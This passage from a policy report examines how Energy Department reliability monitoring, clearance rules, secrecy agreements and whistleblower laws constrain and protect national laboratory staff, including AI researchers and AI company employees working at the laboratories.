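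Members take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and anyone who does not appear within two hours counts as having refused. They must report any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five days of sick leave, they must see a site doctor or psychologist before resuming normal duties. Using a hallucinogen even once in the previous five years disqualifies them. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

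### What supervisors and colleagues must report

Members must report any behaviour by another member that could suggest unreliability. The rule's examples include illegal drug use, threats of violence and suicidal tendencies, which most people would want to know about in someone who handles nuclear weapons. They also include hostility to authority, failure to follow work directives, moodiness and "the appearance of being under unusual stress".

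These descriptions could easily fit someone in a dispute over safety. Suppose the Oak Ridge engineer belonged to the programme and, after reporting the ventilation alarm, argued with her manager, slept badly and refused to enter the building. A supervisor could report these as signs of strain in good faith or out of spite, and the report would read the same. No clause in Part 712 stops a supervisor from treating her complaint as evidence that she is unreliable, and the rule requires officials to resolve any doubt about her eligibility against her.

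### Temporary removal, review and appeal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take her off sensitive duties at once. He can do this alone, whereas a drug test on suspicion requires two managers or supervisors to agree. At a laboratory, both the supervisor and the management official who handles the removal may work for the contractor, but only the department can revoke her certification.

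| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Supervisor removes the employee and tells the management official | 24 hours |
| Management official notifies her in writing | 5 business days from the temporary removal |
| Officials reinstate her, extend the removal or revoke her certification | No limit |
| She asks for reconsideration or a hearing | 20 working days from notice of revocation |
| Judge from the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) decides after a hearing | 30 days from the transcript or the close of the record |
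| Department sends out the decision | 10 days |
| Either side asks an under secretary to review it | 20 working days |
| Under secretary decides | No limit |

If she asks only for reconsideration, the federal manager who revoked her certification answers within 20 working days, and his answer is final. At a hearing, she must show that the revocation was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify her return. The judge cannot consider evidence that she has reformed or recovered since the manager's decision.

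An employee gains the right to a hearing only when the manager revokes her certification. During a temporary removal, however long, she has nothing to appeal under Part 712. Under the rule, temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut her pay, but a contractor may cut it anyway.

Roman Gonzales guarded spent nuclear fuel at Idaho National Laboratory for its operator, Battelle Energy Alliance. He took prescribed opiates for a back injury, with the company's knowledge. *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (Christen, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how a new company doctor objected to the medication in 2018, although it had not changed since 2014. A social worker then interviewed Gonzales and concluded that he was not reliable. Battelle suspended him from the reliability programme and moved him to the badging office at lower pay. It told the Department of Energy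 that he would be evaluated for substance abuse, but it never arranged the evaluation or sent his case to the department for a final decision.

That November Battelle also revoked his fitness-for-duty certificate, a separate medical requirement for guards. Around the same time, he learned that managers had told colleagues he was losing his job for being an "opioid abuser", and he complained by email. Battelle soon gave him notice and dismissed him in January 2019. In August 2024 a jury found that the company had retaliated against him and had discriminated against him because it regarded him as disabled. The jury rejected his other claims, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in April 2026.

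Battelle suspended Gonzales months before he complained, so the retaliation verdict cannot be about the suspension. His case is still a warning for dissenters, because the company kept him off his job for about half a year without getting the federal decision the rule requires.

### Why the department wants such strict rules

Part 712 aims to find people whose judgement or reliability may be impaired, before they cause harm. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), the notice that last overhauled the rule, says it covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials and explosive devices. Wrongly removing a technician from a post is less harmful than keeping one who might help someone steal enough plutonium for a bomb. The department considers the programme important enough to propose a five-year expiry date for it, compared with one year for Part 708.

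Sigiefredo Sanchez's case shows that the danger need not involve bad intentions. He worked for the department's nuclear transport office, taking emergency calls and relaying locations and directions to the commanders of nuclear convoys, according to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. While reading a report aloud to colleagues, he mixed up words and numbers because of a reading disorder he did not know he had. After the diagnosis he lost his certification, and the department later fired him (Justia's summary of *Sanchez v. Moniz*, 2017). The department may have treated him badly by refusing the accommodations he asked for, but it had good reason to worry about a dispatcher who mixed up numbers.

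The programme is also meant to help staff get treatment. People who complete approved drug or alcohol rehabilitation can return, with follow-up tests for three years. The psychologist may share evaluation results only with designated site doctors. The yearly training must cover how to report safety concerns, which may lead some members to see speaking up as part of the job.

### How the department takes away a clearance

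The department can suspend an employee's clearance even when it has no complaint about her work. Under Part 710 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, the local security office can recommend suspension if it receives damaging information that it cannot resolve. A federal manager has two working days to decide. The department then tells the employee's laboratory and any other agency where it knows she holds a clearance.

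She has 20 days from the department's formal letter to request a hearing before an OHA judge. The hearing should begin within 60 days of OHA receiving her request, and the judge should decide within 30 days of receiving the transcript. Either side can appeal to a panel of three headquarters employees. In some circumstances the judge can consider classified evidence that she is not allowed to see, and she gets a summary only as far as security permits. The judge must ignore any harm that losing her would do to the department's work.

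A weapons physicist without a clearance cannot read her own files or enter many areas unescorted. If she loses her clearance case, she must normally wait a year before asking the department to reconsider. She also needs a genuine job offer that requires a clearance, and either new evidence or proof that she has reformed. Few employers will hold a post open for someone who may never be able to start. She might find unclassified work elsewhere, but the few employers in nuclear weapons design all need cleared staff.

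### Why courts seldom review the decision

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a civilian employee a clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the denial. It reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone will protect secrets, and that people with security expertise should make it. Other courts have since used the same reasoning to decline to review clearance decisions themselves.

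Courts may therefore refuse to hear an employee's claim even if she can show that officials wanted to punish her. Ronnie Foote alleged that a department psychologist had recommended against certifying him because of his race, and the D.C. Circuit (2014) held that *Egan* barred his claim.

As Christen explains, however, *Egan* does not protect every decision that affects a nuclear job:

| Court and year | Decision the employee challenged | Could a court review it? |
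|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Energy Department's refusal to certify Foote | No |
| Tenth Circuit, 2017 | Energy Department's revocation of Sanchez's certification | No |
| Tenth Circuit, 1994 | Air Force contractor's denial of a clearance, under power the Air Force had delegated | No |
| Sixth Circuit, 2016 | Revocation of a nuclear plant guard's medical clearance | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Battelle's revocation of Gonzales's fitness certificate | Yes |

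The Ninth Circuit also rejected Battelle's argument that *Egan* protected its temporary suspension of Gonzales from the programme. The department keeps the power to revoke a certification, and Battelle had never asked it to do so. The ruling helps staff at Livermore, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

Awkwardly, the ruling also leaves a contractor more open to a lawsuit if it suspends an employee and leaves her waiting than if it sends the case to the department and the department revokes her certification. After a revocation, the contractor has a much better argument that courts cannot review the matter. It is less clear whether the employee could still sue over a malicious report that started the process.

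Some courts are stricter with whistleblowers. According to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, a Fifth Circuit panel held that it had no power to review a former contractor employee's retaliation claim under the False Claims Act, a law on fraud against the government.

### The law against retaliatory clearance decisions

Congress has created a remedy outside the courts. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids federal officials to suspend or revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and it explicitly covers contractors' employees. It protects disclosures to an employee's supervisors, an inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence, among others. The employee must reasonably believe she is reporting mismanagement, abuse of authority, a breach of federal law, grossly wasteful spending, or a danger to the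 public that is both substantial and specific.

She has 90 days to appeal within the agency. As under the other whistleblower laws, she must show that her disclosure was a contributing factor, but the government has a much easier case to make. It only has to prove that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway, and the people judging the case must give "the utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. If she wins, the agency must restore her position as nearly as it reasonably can, and may pay up to $300,000 in compensatory damages.

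The law has gaps for laboratory staff. It binds only "agency personnel", so it does not cover a contractor's manager who maliciously reports an employee to the security office. The employee would have to use Part 708 or Section 4712 against her employer instead. The agency can restore her clearance, but the law does not explicitly let it order a contractor to reinstate her.

She also cannot appeal a suspension for an investigation if it lasts a year or less, or if the agency head certifies that it needs to last longer. Part 710 lets her ask the Energy Department's inspector general to review a suspension she believes is retaliatory, but the clearance case continues during the review.

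Section 3341(j) may not cover removal from the Human Reliability Program. It applies to clearances and decisions about access to classified information, while the programme mainly controls access to nuclear materials and weapons. Yet courts have refused to review the department's certification decisions, treating them like clearance decisions. An employee who loses certification could therefore have neither the chance to sue nor the protection of section 3341(j).

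Another statute, the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, might fill part of that gap. It requires the Secretary of Energy to run a programme that protects staff in defence work, including contractors' employees, from dismissal, demotion or other discrimination for making protected disclosures. How much this helps depends on how the department runs the programme.

If the agency rejects an AI researcher's appeal under section 3341(j), she can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence within 60 days, but the law gives her no right to court review. The current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so a researcher whose warning embarrassed that body could have to appeal to its chairman.

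Presidential Policy Directive 19 contains a similar ban, and a guide for federal staff, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, tells them to take such complaints to their agency's inspector general. The Energy Department did not handle its first case under the directive until fiscal 2023. This may be because retaliation through clearances is rare, or because staff don't know about the remedy or don't expect it to work.

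### Workers who blamed a review on their warnings

The clearest allegation comes from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. A worker named Smith said that two managers had prompted a review of her reliability because she had raised safety and security concerns. According to the Department of Energy (2021), she told the plant's ethics and employee concerns staff and its head psychologist that the managers were targeting her. Her claim shows that she believed the managers were using the reliability programme against her, but does not establish that they were.

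The people who run the programme can come under pressure too. In 2012 Michael Doughty became Y-12's management official for the programme, which meant he decided whether other workers were reliable. Tabirian reported in the trade publication NS&D Monitor that Doughty later sued BWX Technologies, which had managed the plant, alleging that it had fired him for reporting violations of federal regulations to the department. His court complaint gives only one side of the dispute.

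A dispute over a similar programme for chemical weapons staff produced a more useful ruling. Van Winkle, a worker disqualified from the programme, complained to the Department of Labor that the disqualification was retaliatory. A judge there concluded that he could not review the claim, but the department's Administrative Review Board held that he could. The ruling did not establish retaliation, but it might help nuclear workers because the same board hears appeals under Section 211.

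None of these cases establishes that a contractor used the Human Reliability Program to punish an employee for raising a safety concern. If such cases existed, many would be missing from the public record, because the employee might accept a transfer, settle, or never learn who reported her.

### Do staff keep quiet because of it?

Court cases are a poor way to measure a chilling effect, because it would consist mostly of warnings that people never give. No public survey appears to compare members of the programme with colleagues at the same site who do similar work outside it.

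Workplace surveys at Energy Department sites are the closest available evidence. They suggest that fear of being identified keeps some people quiet, but they cannot separate the effect of reliability monitoring from that of bad managers or ordinary job insecurity.

The duty to report one's own health problems may discourage people from being open about them. In a 2026 clearance case, a member of the programme had disclosed a 70 percent disability rating for post-traumatic stress disorder about six months after receiving it. An OHA judge later concluded that the Department of Energy should not restore his clearance. His diagnosis was not necessarily the reason, but colleagues who heard only the outline of the case might decide not to see a therapist. Someone already hiding a health problem also has a strong reason to avoid a dispute that could draw scrutiny.

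The department could test for a chilling effect with information it should already have. It could compare how often members are temporarily removed within a few months of raising a safety concern with the rate for members who raised no concern. A higher rate among those who raised concerns would show which cases deserve an outside review, but it would not prove retaliation, since a real crisis at work can cause both the concern and the removal.

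### Would AI staff have to join?

Most AI workers at the laboratories would not have to join the reliability monitoring program under the rule's three specifically nuclear categories. An engineer who trains a weapons simulation may see a lot of Restricted Data without going near plutonium or a bomb. One who works on a model for planning nuclear shipments might have to join, if she can see weaknesses in their security.

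The fourth category could cover many more people. It includes any post with "the potential to significantly impact national security" and does not explicitly require the work to be nuclear. A site's federal manager could nominate the post of someone who controls a powerful classified model, and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration or another senior official could approve it without changing the regulation. An employee could object that the programme's history and most of its definitions concern nuclear weapons, but the wording favours the department.

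One useful limit on monitoring is that the manager must analyse a post's risks before nominating it, and the site must, if practicable, use other controls that would make monitoring the person unnecessary. A laboratory that could prevent any engineer acting alone from copying a model should therefore do so before requiring psychological evaluations.

If the department adds her post, she must sign the programme's releases and waivers immediately or leave the post. She would also need a Q clearance, even if her AI work had nothing to do with nuclear secrets.

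### A programme for people with access to model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The main dangers from insiders are theft and tampering, so yearly medical examinations matter less for people with access to weights than for people who handle explosives.

Existing proposals concentrate on access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems, giving fewer people access and setting up insider-threat programmes. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, went further and called for clearances, intensive vetting and constant monitoring of staff.

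A sensible programme would begin with the technical controls. It could require two people to approve any copying of the weights, record every attempt and let most researchers use the model without being able to download it. Background checks and continuing review could then apply to the few people who could still get around those controls.

The programme would also need protections for dissent that Part 712 lacks. It should state that raising a concern, or refusing to approve an unsafe model, is not evidence of unreliability. Someone outside the employee's project should review any removal within days, and her pay should continue until the final decision.

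Removing someone's access can weaken a warning about an AI model more than it would weaken the Oak Ridge engineer's warning. The engineer can still describe the ventilation alarm after losing access to the building, and an inspector can go and look at it. But a tester who loses access to a model may be unable to reproduce the behaviour that worried her. The laboratory should therefore preserve the model and her test records before it removes her access, as it should when someone files a differing opinion.

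## What may laboratory staff say or publish?

A tester who has lost access to a model may still want to tell people what it did. She can give her opinion of AI policy, and she can usually publish unclassified work once the laboratory has cleared it. Beyond that, she has to consider her secrecy agreement with the government, her employer's confidentiality terms and the laboratory's review of her writing. None of these should stop her from reporting fraud to an inspector general, but she has to use a secure channel if the report contains secrets.

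### The secrecy agreement with the government

People who hold a security clearance sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the federal government. It bound nearly 5 million people in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

The agreement covers only classified information, but it lasts for life. Under ODNI's *Standard Form 312* (2013), the duties apply during the signer's access "and at all times thereafter", unless the government releases her in writing. A physicist who left Livermore 20 years ago still can't describe a classified design in her memoirs. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

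A signer who breaks the agreement can lose her clearance. The government can also ask a court to block publication and claim whatever she earned from the disclosure. Under the 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 2003.20), a signer was not liable for mistakenly disclosing classified information if no more than "pure speculation" suggested at the time that it was classified.

### Criminal penalties

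Someone who leaks secrets can also face prosecution. The Atomic Energy Act has its own offences for Restricted Data, and two general criminal laws cover other secrets:

| Offence | Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor employee knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Atomic Energy Act, section 227 | $12,500 fine |
| Anyone discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country | Atomic Energy Act, section 224 | 10 years and $50,000 |
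| Anyone discloses Restricted Data intending that result | Atomic Energy Act, section 224 | Life and $100,000 |
| Disclosing national defence information without authority | 18 U.S.C. 793, part of the Espionage Act | 10 years and a fine |
| Removing classified documents to keep them in an unauthorised place | 18 U.S.C. 1924 | 5 years and a fine |

Prosecutors could seek heavier penalties than the $12,500 fine by using the Espionage Act, because a weapons secret is usually national defence information too. Neither that Act nor the Atomic Energy Act has an exception for someone who leaks to warn the public. Classified AI work with no nuclear content would not be Restricted Data, so only the last two rows would apply to it.

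The employer can also be fined. In 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration fined the company then running Los Alamos $192,500 for several violations of the rules on classified information (Bradley, 2015, *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies*). I know of no comparable fine for withholding a harmless paper, so a cautious laboratory has a reason to withhold one.

### The employer's confidentiality terms

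A laboratory operator can also require its staff to protect unclassified information, such as trade secrets, personnel records and data from a partner company. How long the duty lasts depends on the agreement. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for example, the laboratory can withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years. An employee who breaks such terms risks dismissal or a lawsuit, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime.

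For AI staff, these terms could cover a great deal. A company that lends a laboratory its model may want to keep the model's design, test results and known faults confidential. A researcher who found a new fault might then be unable to publish the finding even if none of it was classified.

### Agreements that try to stop whistleblowers

In November 2012 the Energy Department asked contractor employees at Hanford to sign an unusual agreement that forbade them to report wrongdoing there without an agency supervisor's approval. Donna Busche, who managed environmental and nuclear safety at the waste treatment plant, signed reluctantly and called the agreement "a gag order" (Washington Post, reprinted in West Hawaii Today, 2014).

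That same month, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act became law. It requires federal nondisclosure agreements to carry a notice that they do not alter existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use any other whistleblower protection. ODNI put the notice in paragraph 10 of Standard Form 312 in 2013. The Department of Energy (2013) sent an acquisition letter on the Act to the contracting officers who use such agreements.

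The notice covers contractor staff too. According to the Department of Justice, agencies may not spend appropriated money to implement or enforce a contractor employee's nondisclosure agreement if it lacks the notice. Agreements for intelligence work are an exception, but they must still make clear that they allow disclosures to Congress or an authorised official that are essential to reporting a substantial violation of law.

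The notice preserves existing rights but does not create new ones, so an employee who relies on it still needs Part 708, Section 211, Section 4712 or another law to protect her from retaliation.

A separate purchasing rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), covers agreements that contractors write themselves. A contractor may not make employees sign or obey terms that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract to an authorised investigator. It must tell staff that any older terms of this kind no longer apply and put the same rule in its subcontracts. A contractor that breaks the rule can lose its federal funding.

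The ban began in a spending law of December 2014, and the following year the Department of Energy (2015) issued its own instructions for applying it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials must add the clause to existing contracts before committing funds from fiscal 2015 or later. Staff at a laboratory with an old contract should therefore have this protection, even if their coverage under Section 4712 is less certain. The council that writes the regulation issued new model text for this part in September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *FAR Council Issues Changes to 4 Parts of Acquisition Regulation*), so an employee should check the wording in her laboratory's current contract.

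The purchasing rule covers only reports of waste, fraud or abuse to investigators such as an inspector general, and it does not mention Congress or dangers to the public. It might not help a tester who thinks a model is unsafe but sees no fraud or waste. It would not have stopped the Hanford agreement either, because it excludes agreements that contractor staff sign at a federal agency's request, though the notice requirement does apply to those agreements.

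### How to report something classified

The purchasing rule leaves Standard Form 312 and other federal agreements on classified information in force. This exception depends on the report's contents, not the employee's clearance. A cleared engineer can email an inspector general about false timesheets, but she can't send him a classified test result over an ordinary network.

A laboratory employee who reports to a permitted recipient must still use a channel cleared for the report's contents. The recipient must have the right clearance and a need to know, and the conversation or document has to stay in approved rooms or on approved systems. The employee could begin with an unclassified message that asks for a cleared contact and gives no details. The contact can then arrange a meeting in a secure room or say which classified network to use.

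Ordinary encryption does not make it acceptable to send classified information over an unclassified system. The official in charge of classification at Los Alamos once encrypted a paper and sent it over such a system to a colleague at Sandia. The paper turned out to be classified, and in *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015), the DOE Office of Inspector General treated the episode as a security incident that he should have reported. A worried AI researcher could easily make the same mistake with an encrypted messaging app.

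### Publication review at Los Alamos and Berkeley

At Los Alamos, a derivative classifier must review new or unmarked material in classified subject areas. Derivative classifiers are trained employees whom the laboratory's classification officer appoints in writing to decide whether documents contain classified information. Some also look for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which the law keeps from the public even though it is not classified.

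The system depends on authors knowing who is authorised to review their work. In 2021 an anonymous complainant alleged that a Triad employee had posed as an authorised reviewer for more than a year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) made four recommendations for preventing unauthorised people from acting as reviewers.

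I know of no published figure for how long a Los Alamos review usually takes. Staff with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category for intelligence secrets, sign a further agreement called Form 4414. It requires them to submit any writing that might draw on those secrets for review, and the agency should answer within 30 working days.

An author who thinks the laboratory has wrongly classified her work can challenge the decision with the department's Office of Classification. For national security information, the agency should answer a formal challenge within 60 days. If it has not answered within 120 days, she can take the case to an interagency panel. The executive order that created this process forbids punishing people for using it. The process does not cover documents that a secrecy agreement required them to submit for review.

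Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs, does no classified research, so its papers don't normally go through a classification review. The checks before release mainly concern patents, export controls and partner companies' confidential data. I know of no standard time for these checks, though a patent application can delay a paper. An author who disagrees with the result of a check would presumably take it up with her managers or the office that raised the problem, since there is no classification decision to challenge.

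### James Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked on nuclear non-proliferation at Los Alamos from 1997. In his spare time he wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons", which called nuclear deterrence a myth and supported President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The laboratory's rules did not require him to submit private work for review, but he did. On 29 January 2013 its classification office approved the article for unlimited release, and the London journal Survival put it online three days later.

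Some managers already disliked his message. Doyle told the Center for Public Integrity that after an article in 2010, his division leader said the laboratory would start reviewing articles for "message and political content". At a meeting, another manager who had read a draft of the new article told him to add pro-nuclear arguments. Doyle's supervisor, who was there, confirmed that nobody at the meeting had raised a concern about secrets.

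After publication, a scientist from the weapons programme complained that the article might contain classified information. A manager said he had heard that a House Armed Services Committee staffer had also asked whether it did. On 7 February three derivative classifiers told Daniel Gerth, the laboratory's chief classification officer, that they had found nothing classified. Gerth overruled them. The department's Office of Classification and the State Department later agreed with him.

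Officials have not said which passage was secret. It was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). Israel's arsenal is widely known, but American officials avoid confirming that it exists.

Doyle had moved drafts between his work and home computers, so security staff demanded the home computer in order to erase them. He refused until they told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he kept it. The laboratory put him on unpaid leave for one day, suspended his Q clearance for a month and cancelled his work travel. It also withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. A manager called that withdrawal routine. Doyle's lawyer said there was no decision to appeal because the laboratory had not formally revoked the access.

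An internal review that September found that both Doyle and those who thought the article was classified had followed the rules in good faith. It found no infringement of intellectual freedom, but criticised unclear policies and poor training.

An official dismissed Doyle's first Part 708 complaint, relying partly on § 708.4(d), which excludes employees who improperly disclose secrets while whistleblowing. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014) rejected that reasoning because a journal is not a permitted recipient, so publishing in one is not a protected disclosure. But it upheld the dismissal because his challenge to the classification was "a debatable assertion", not a disclosure of a substantial violation of law. It also found no abuse of authority, since classifying documents was Gerth's job.

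The ruling came on 24 June 2014. The laboratory dismissed Doyle on 8 July, a day after the Center for Public Integrity had asked the weapons agency about his case.

### Was it the article or the budget?

Los Alamos attributed James Doyle's dismissal to "unavailable funding" and said it was "unrelated to his publications or professional writings". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to the Department of Energy Regarding Termination of Dr. James Doyle* (2014), which several watchdog groups signed, quotes this explanation and calls it suspect because hundreds of other underfunded employees kept their jobs. The laboratory laid off 14 of its more than 10,000 staff that year, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015). That group campaigns against nuclear weapons and had published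 a report by Doyle.

The laboratory's account also has some support. Doyle's former supervisor, who spoke well of his work, said funding for his kind of expertise had been hard to find in recent years. I find the timing suspicious, but it does not establish why the laboratory chose him.

In September 2014 Frank Klotz, head of the weapons agency, asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate Doyle's dismissal. The department told Doyle's lawyer that it would "not tolerate retaliation" for views in scholarly publications, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior DOE Official Wants Probe Into Firing of Los Alamos Dissident*. Almost a year later, Doyle (2015) complained in *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the Energy Secretary, that no such investigation had taken place.

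The inspector general reported on the classification office in February 2015. He found six misclassified documents and blamed four of the errors on Gerth's office, which had failed to distribute a new bulletin in time or explain how to apply it. One of the four errors involved an unnamed article that closely matches Doyle's. Two analysts who lacked the guidance had judged the article unclassified, one of them after publication. Senior managers had dismissed complaints about the office as coming from disgruntled employees. Gerth called the report "technically inaccurate".

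These findings give Doyle limited support. They suggest that the first reviewer made an honest mistake, but they are based on the article being classified. The inspector general did not examine whether the laboratory classifies too much, which was Doyle's main complaint. Doyle also alleged that in April 2013 Gerth had cleared an official laboratory publication containing the same information.

Doyle filed a second complaint about losing his job, and the department accepted it in November 2014. Mediation began in January. Jacobson (2015) reported in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* that the laboratory had offered him three and a half months' severance pay and that he wanted 18 to 24 months. In August 2015 the laboratory's operator asked the Office of Hearings and Appeals to dismiss the case. I know of no public ruling or settlement after that.

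### What would change for an AI researcher

Many AI researchers post a paper when they finish it and discuss it online the same day. On a classified project they would have to wait for a review, and they might never be able to publish the result or use it to get another job. The secrecy agreement lasts for life, so it would still bind them after they resigned.

Writing at home would not avoid the problem either. The head of the department's Office of Classification warned in Doyle's case that readers assume a laboratory employee's article draws on secret knowledge, so it needs review even if the employee wrote it privately. A blog post or social media reply about AI risk by someone who works on a classified model could raise the same concern.

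A researcher may also have to keep quiet about things that everyone else is discussing. Information can stay classified after it leaks, and the department has a "no comment" policy for classified information in the public domain. If a newspaper published an account of a secret model, a researcher who worked on it could not confirm or correct it. Doyle would not even give interviewers the title of his article, which was still available online.

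Ordinary working habits could cause breaches too. Doyle got into trouble over drafts on a home computer. An AI researcher might paste a paragraph into a commercial chatbot to improve the wording, which would put any secrets in the paragraph on an outside company's servers.

Reviewers will probably disagree more often about AI than about weapons design, for which they have decades of guidance. They would have to decide, for example, whether a general training method becomes secret once a weapons laboratory uses it. After Doyle's dismissal, the Federation of American Scientists argued that two reviewers should not be able to reach opposite conclusions about the same manuscript. Klotz called the federation's request for clearer guidance "worthwhile and welcome", according to its *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity*.

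Better guidance will not prevent every reversal, so I think written approval to publish should protect the author. If the laboratory later decides the paper is classified, she would have to stop distributing it and help remove the copies. She should not lose pay, her security clearance or her job for publishing what the laboratory had approved, unless she misled the reviewer.

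## Which rules cover AI company employees at a laboratory?

An engineer who works at a national laboratory but stays on an AI company's payroll can clearly use Part 708 only if her company sells something to the Energy Department or the laboratory. If the company is a research partner, a customer or a donor, she probably cannot. But anyone who gets a clearance signs Standard Form 312, a secrecy agreement, whoever pays her salary. Company staff could therefore have the same secrecy duties as laboratory employees without their protections under Part 708.

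### What makes a company a contractor

Part 708 in the eCFR defines a contractor as "a seller of goods or services" that holds a contract with the department, or a subcontract under one, "to perform work directly related to activities at DOE-owned or -leased facilities". A company that adapts a model for Los Alamos for a fee easily meets this definition, but one that lends the laboratory a model free of charge might not, because it is not obviously selling anything.

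Under Part 708, an employee can file a complaint only against her own employer, so an AI company's engineer could not file one against Livermore's operator for barring her from the site.

It is less clear whether an AI company's engineer has to work at the site to be covered. An older version of the Department of Energy's rule covered only procurement contracts (purchases). It also covered only work done on site, except for employees of the companies running the sites. The current definition has neither limit, so an engineer who maintains Livermore's software from an office in San Francisco could argue that she is covered, which the old rule would have ruled out. Her employer could reply that a general service with thousands of customers is not "directly related" to one laboratory's activities.

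A 2006 edition of the Department of Energy's purchasing rules required contracting officers to include a whistleblower clause in contracts for work directly related to the department's sites. If a company's contract has that clause, its staff have good evidence that both parties expected Part 708 to apply.

Corporate structure can complicate coverage. If an AI company signs its government contracts through a subsidiary but pays its engineers through the parent, the parent could argue that it is not the contractor. No published decision by the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) appears to settle how Part 708 applies to an AI developer's staff.

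### Sales, partnerships and gifts

The simplest arrangement is a subcontract, in which the laboratory's operator pays the company to install, adapt or test a model. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the laboratory normally contributes staff and equipment, but not money, to joint research. The company can also pay the laboratory to do work for it. Under a user-facility agreement, the company's researchers get time on equipment such as a supercomputer.

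A memorandum of understanding usually commits the parties to much less. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a way to "explore opportunities" for more joint work. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, the signatories had either expressed interest or already had projects with the department and its laboratories. FedScoop reported that one of them, the materials company Radical AI, had no active project with the department and negotiated changes to its memorandum. The 24 memoranda may therefore differ, so an employee would need to see her own company's.

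The table shows how the three whistleblower laws probably apply to company staff if the arrangement is the company's only link to the department. It does not account for Section 4712's exclusion for intelligence work. Even where Section 211 covers an employee, it protects her only if her warning concerns nuclear law.

| Arrangement | Part 708 | Section 211 | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontract for work at the laboratory | Yes: the company sells services for site activities | Yes, if the department indemnifies the company for nuclear accidents | Yes: the statute covers subcontractors |
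| CRADA | Unsettled, probably no: the company is a partner, not a seller | Unsettled, probably no: the company would need to be an indemnified contractor | Unsettled: the statute does not define "contractor" |
| Work the company pays for | No: the company is the buyer | No: the company is not the department's contractor | No: the company is the customer |
| User-facility agreement | No: the company uses equipment and sells nothing | No: same reason | No: the company receives no contract or grant |
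| Memorandum of understanding | No: there is no sale | No: same reason | No: there is no contract or grant |
| Donated computing credits | No: a gift is not a sale | No: same reason | No: the company gives and receives nothing |
| Model in the company's own cloud, for a fee | Unsettled: the work may not relate directly to the site | Unsettled: depends on indemnity | Yes: the company is a paid contractor or subcontractor |

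Many companies will have more than one arrangement with a laboratory. A company that donates credits and also sells technical support is a seller for the support work. An engineer who works only on the donated service could still argue that her employer is a contractor, but the company would respond that her complaint is unrelated to the paid contract.

Section 4712 raises a similar question more broadly, because it does not require a link to an Energy Department site. Employees of an AI company that has a contract with any civilian agency could argue that they work for a federal contractor and can report wrongdoing on another contractor's federal contract, including the laboratory operator's. The statute's wording allows this argument, but a judge might require a connection to the AI company's own contract.

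The agreements under which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run at the weapons laboratories do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies to those agreements.

### The Genesis Mission's model agreements

The Department of Energy has published template agreements for companies and universities that receive Genesis Mission research funding. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) include a funding agreement with the department, a "Bridge Agreement" with the laboratory and an agreement on data.

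The funding agreement is an "other transaction", a flexible form of federal agreement. Under its terms, it is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. Section 4712 protects the staff of contractors and grant recipients, so it may not cover employees working under this agreement. An engineer could argue that her employer is a contractor in the ordinary sense because it has signed a binding agreement to do paid work for an agency. Her employer could answer that Congress listed the kinds of funding it meant to cover and left out other transactions. University researchers on Genesis projects would face the same question if they are funded this way.

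Part 708 may suit these recipients slightly better, because its definition includes any "other type of contract" with the department. A recipient is paid to do research, so it might count as a seller of services. The research would still have to relate directly to activities at a department site. That is easier to show for a team working on a laboratory's supercomputer than for one that only borrows a dataset.

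Section 211 is unlikely to help. It requires the department to indemnify the company for nuclear accidents, while the sample funding agreement contains a general promise by the recipient to indemnify the government.

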